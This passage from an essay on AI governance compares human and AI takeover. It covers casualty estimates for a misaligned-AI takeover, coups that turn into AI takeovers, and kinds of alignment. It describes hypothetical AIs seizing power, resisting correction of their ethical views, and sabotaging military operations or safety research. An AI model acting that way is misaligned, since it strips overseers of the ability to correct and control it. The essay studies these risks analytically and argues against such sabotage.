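He also suggests that some people are nasty in order to get ahead, and might behave better once they had everything they wanted. Stalin does not fit this idea well, because his police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, after he had defeated his main rivals. He may still have feared plots, though, and a ruler with an invincible AI army would have less to fear.

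Much of the criticism of Davidson concerns extinction. In the discussion of an earlier draft, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, one reader argued that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, whereas an AI that took over would have unpredictable goals, many of which would be incompatible with human survival. Another replied that conquerors have always needed other people, and that Hitler might well have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone he chose with an AI.

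The first reader answered that most of what people want, beyond food and shelter, involves other people. Even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower needs people to be alive. The other reader thought AIs could fill this role too, perhaps better than humans. Nobody knows whether a dictator would find that satisfying. The first reader also pointed out that as long as some people are alive, they might one day escape a bad ruler, but extinction is permanent.

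Redwood Research estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of the people alive on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. An AI might kill people to gain control, or as a side effect of covering the planet with industry. But letting them live would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them, though perhaps only in a shelter on a ruined planet.

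The commenter who doubted partial success gives at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that such an AI would care even that much. Redwood Research puts the chance at about 85 per cent, counting outside incentives such as possible deals with aliens. People who have thought hard about the question differ this much, so the exact figures aren't very reliable.

#### Competence

An AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely capable, so Davidson expects it to avoid stupid and disastrous mistakes, for example in handling threats. He considers this a very big advantage over a human ruler, but admits that a human who took an AI's advice could do just as well. The advantage therefore depends on whether the ruler listens, and dictators often reject advice they dislike.

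A bungling tyrant may also be easier to remove than one who never makes a mistake.

#### How one takeover could lead to the other

One reader wrote that Davidson's arguments had convinced them of the opposite, that a human takeover would probably be better than an AI takeover. Davidson has at least shown that a human ruler isn't obviously safer than an AI. In the worst cases, a person is more likely to keep victims alive to suffer, while an AI is more likely to leave no one alive.

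The two kinds of takeover may also be hard to separate. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a person who uses AI to seize power has to trust it to carry out the coup, and can't easily use other people to control it. If the AI has goals of its own, the plotter has given it a good opportunity to take power for itself. A human coup could therefore become an AI takeover, and the plotter might not realize this until late.

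### Aligned with whom

People who want AI to be "aligned with human values" may mean different things. They may want it to obey its user, the company that made it, the law, or the principles people would accept after careful thought. Forethought calls obedience to a particular person or group "intent alignment", and acting on some view of ethics "moral alignment".

In one of its examples, a general planning a coup is using an AI to set up a new regiment, and tells it to make the regiment's AI systems loyal to him alone and able to break the law. The AI obeys the law itself, but it does as he asks because nothing forbids it to build other AIs that don't. A different AI realises what the general is planning, refuses and reports him.

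| What the AI follows | What it does for the general | How it could be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Its user | Builds the regiment | It will help any user, however bad the plan |
| Its maker | Whatever the company's rules require | Someone at the company could plan a coup |
| The law | May build systems that break the law, without breaking it itself | Laws have gaps, and rulers can change them |
| What people would endorse on reflection | Probably refuses and reports him | It may be wrong about what they would endorse |

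The AI that builds the regiment is perfectly aligned with the general. It has no goals of its own and obeys every order, but it endangers everyone else in the country.

Amodei gives an example of a gap in the law. He thinks it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record every conversation held in public. Until recently the recordings would have been nearly useless, because no one could listen to them all. An AI could transcribe them and work out how loyal each citizen was, and an AI that followed only the law might do this without objecting.

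Forethought suggests a further kind, called "compromise alignment", in which those who hold power agree beforehand on how AIs will behave. Two rival countries, for instance, might negotiate rules under which neither side's AI would help overthrow the other's government, which could prevent a war. But the agreement would include whoever was strong enough to demand a say, and might do nothing for a minority that both governments mistreated.

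#### Machines more ethical than people

Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, think that copying human conduct would set too low a standard, because people are "far from reliably human-friendly" and find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers. A superintelligence no better than people would amplify these faults, so they want machines to be ethically as well as intellectually superhuman. They add that you couldn't safely teach even your own side's AI that some people's suffering doesn't matter, because it might later apply the lesson to you.

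Price and Vold see two problems with their proposal. The first is how to tell machines what to aim for when people disagree about ethics and are often confused about it. The second is that machines that succeeded might restrict people's freedom. They might, for example, stop people from favouring their own group, and do it so smoothly that nobody noticed. Price and Vold compare this to life in "a well-curated moral zoo". Losing the freedom to do wrong can be progress, as it was when countries banned slavery, but people made that decision themselves and could argue about it afterwards.

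An AI that acts on its own view of ethics is also harder to correct. If its view is slightly wrong, the AI may see an attempt to change that view as an attempt to make it do wrong, and resist. An obedient AI with the same mistaken view would let its developers fix the mistake.

An AI that acts on a good ethical view can still cause bad results. In another of Forethought's examples, a military AI sabotages an operation that it reasonably believes is unjust. The president concludes that the model is dangerous and replaces it with a competitor's model that does whatever it is told.

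As a middle course, Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* recommends giving AIs some concern for society, like that of a lorry driver who stops to help at a crash. This concern should consist of simple habits, such as pointing out a large risk, and should always come second to rules against deceiving people or evading their control. An AI with these habits would have less reason to seize power than one that aimed to make humanity flourish.

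An AI that followed such rules strictly might do less good in a situation that nobody had foreseen. An AI's good intentions could also make its bad behaviour harder to interpret. If developers caught a model sabotaging safety research, they would need to know whether it was seeking power or trying to stop research that it believed would help someone plant a secret loyalty in an AI. Forethought proposes forbidding all sabotage, so that developers can treat any case as a sign that something has gone wrong, whatever the model's reasons.

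According to Forethought, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave allows it to give some weight to protecting good social institutions, whereas OpenAI's equivalent forbids its models to adopt the benefit of society as a goal of their own. The models don't always behave as these documents say they should.

Forethought also reports a suggestion that companies use both kinds of AI. The public would get the good citizens, while the models that help build new AI inside the company would simply be helpful and easy to correct, because a hidden goal in those models could spread to their successors. But the obedient models would take orders from the same insiders who, according to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, might use them to seize power. To guard against that, even the obedient models would have to refuse some orders from their makers.
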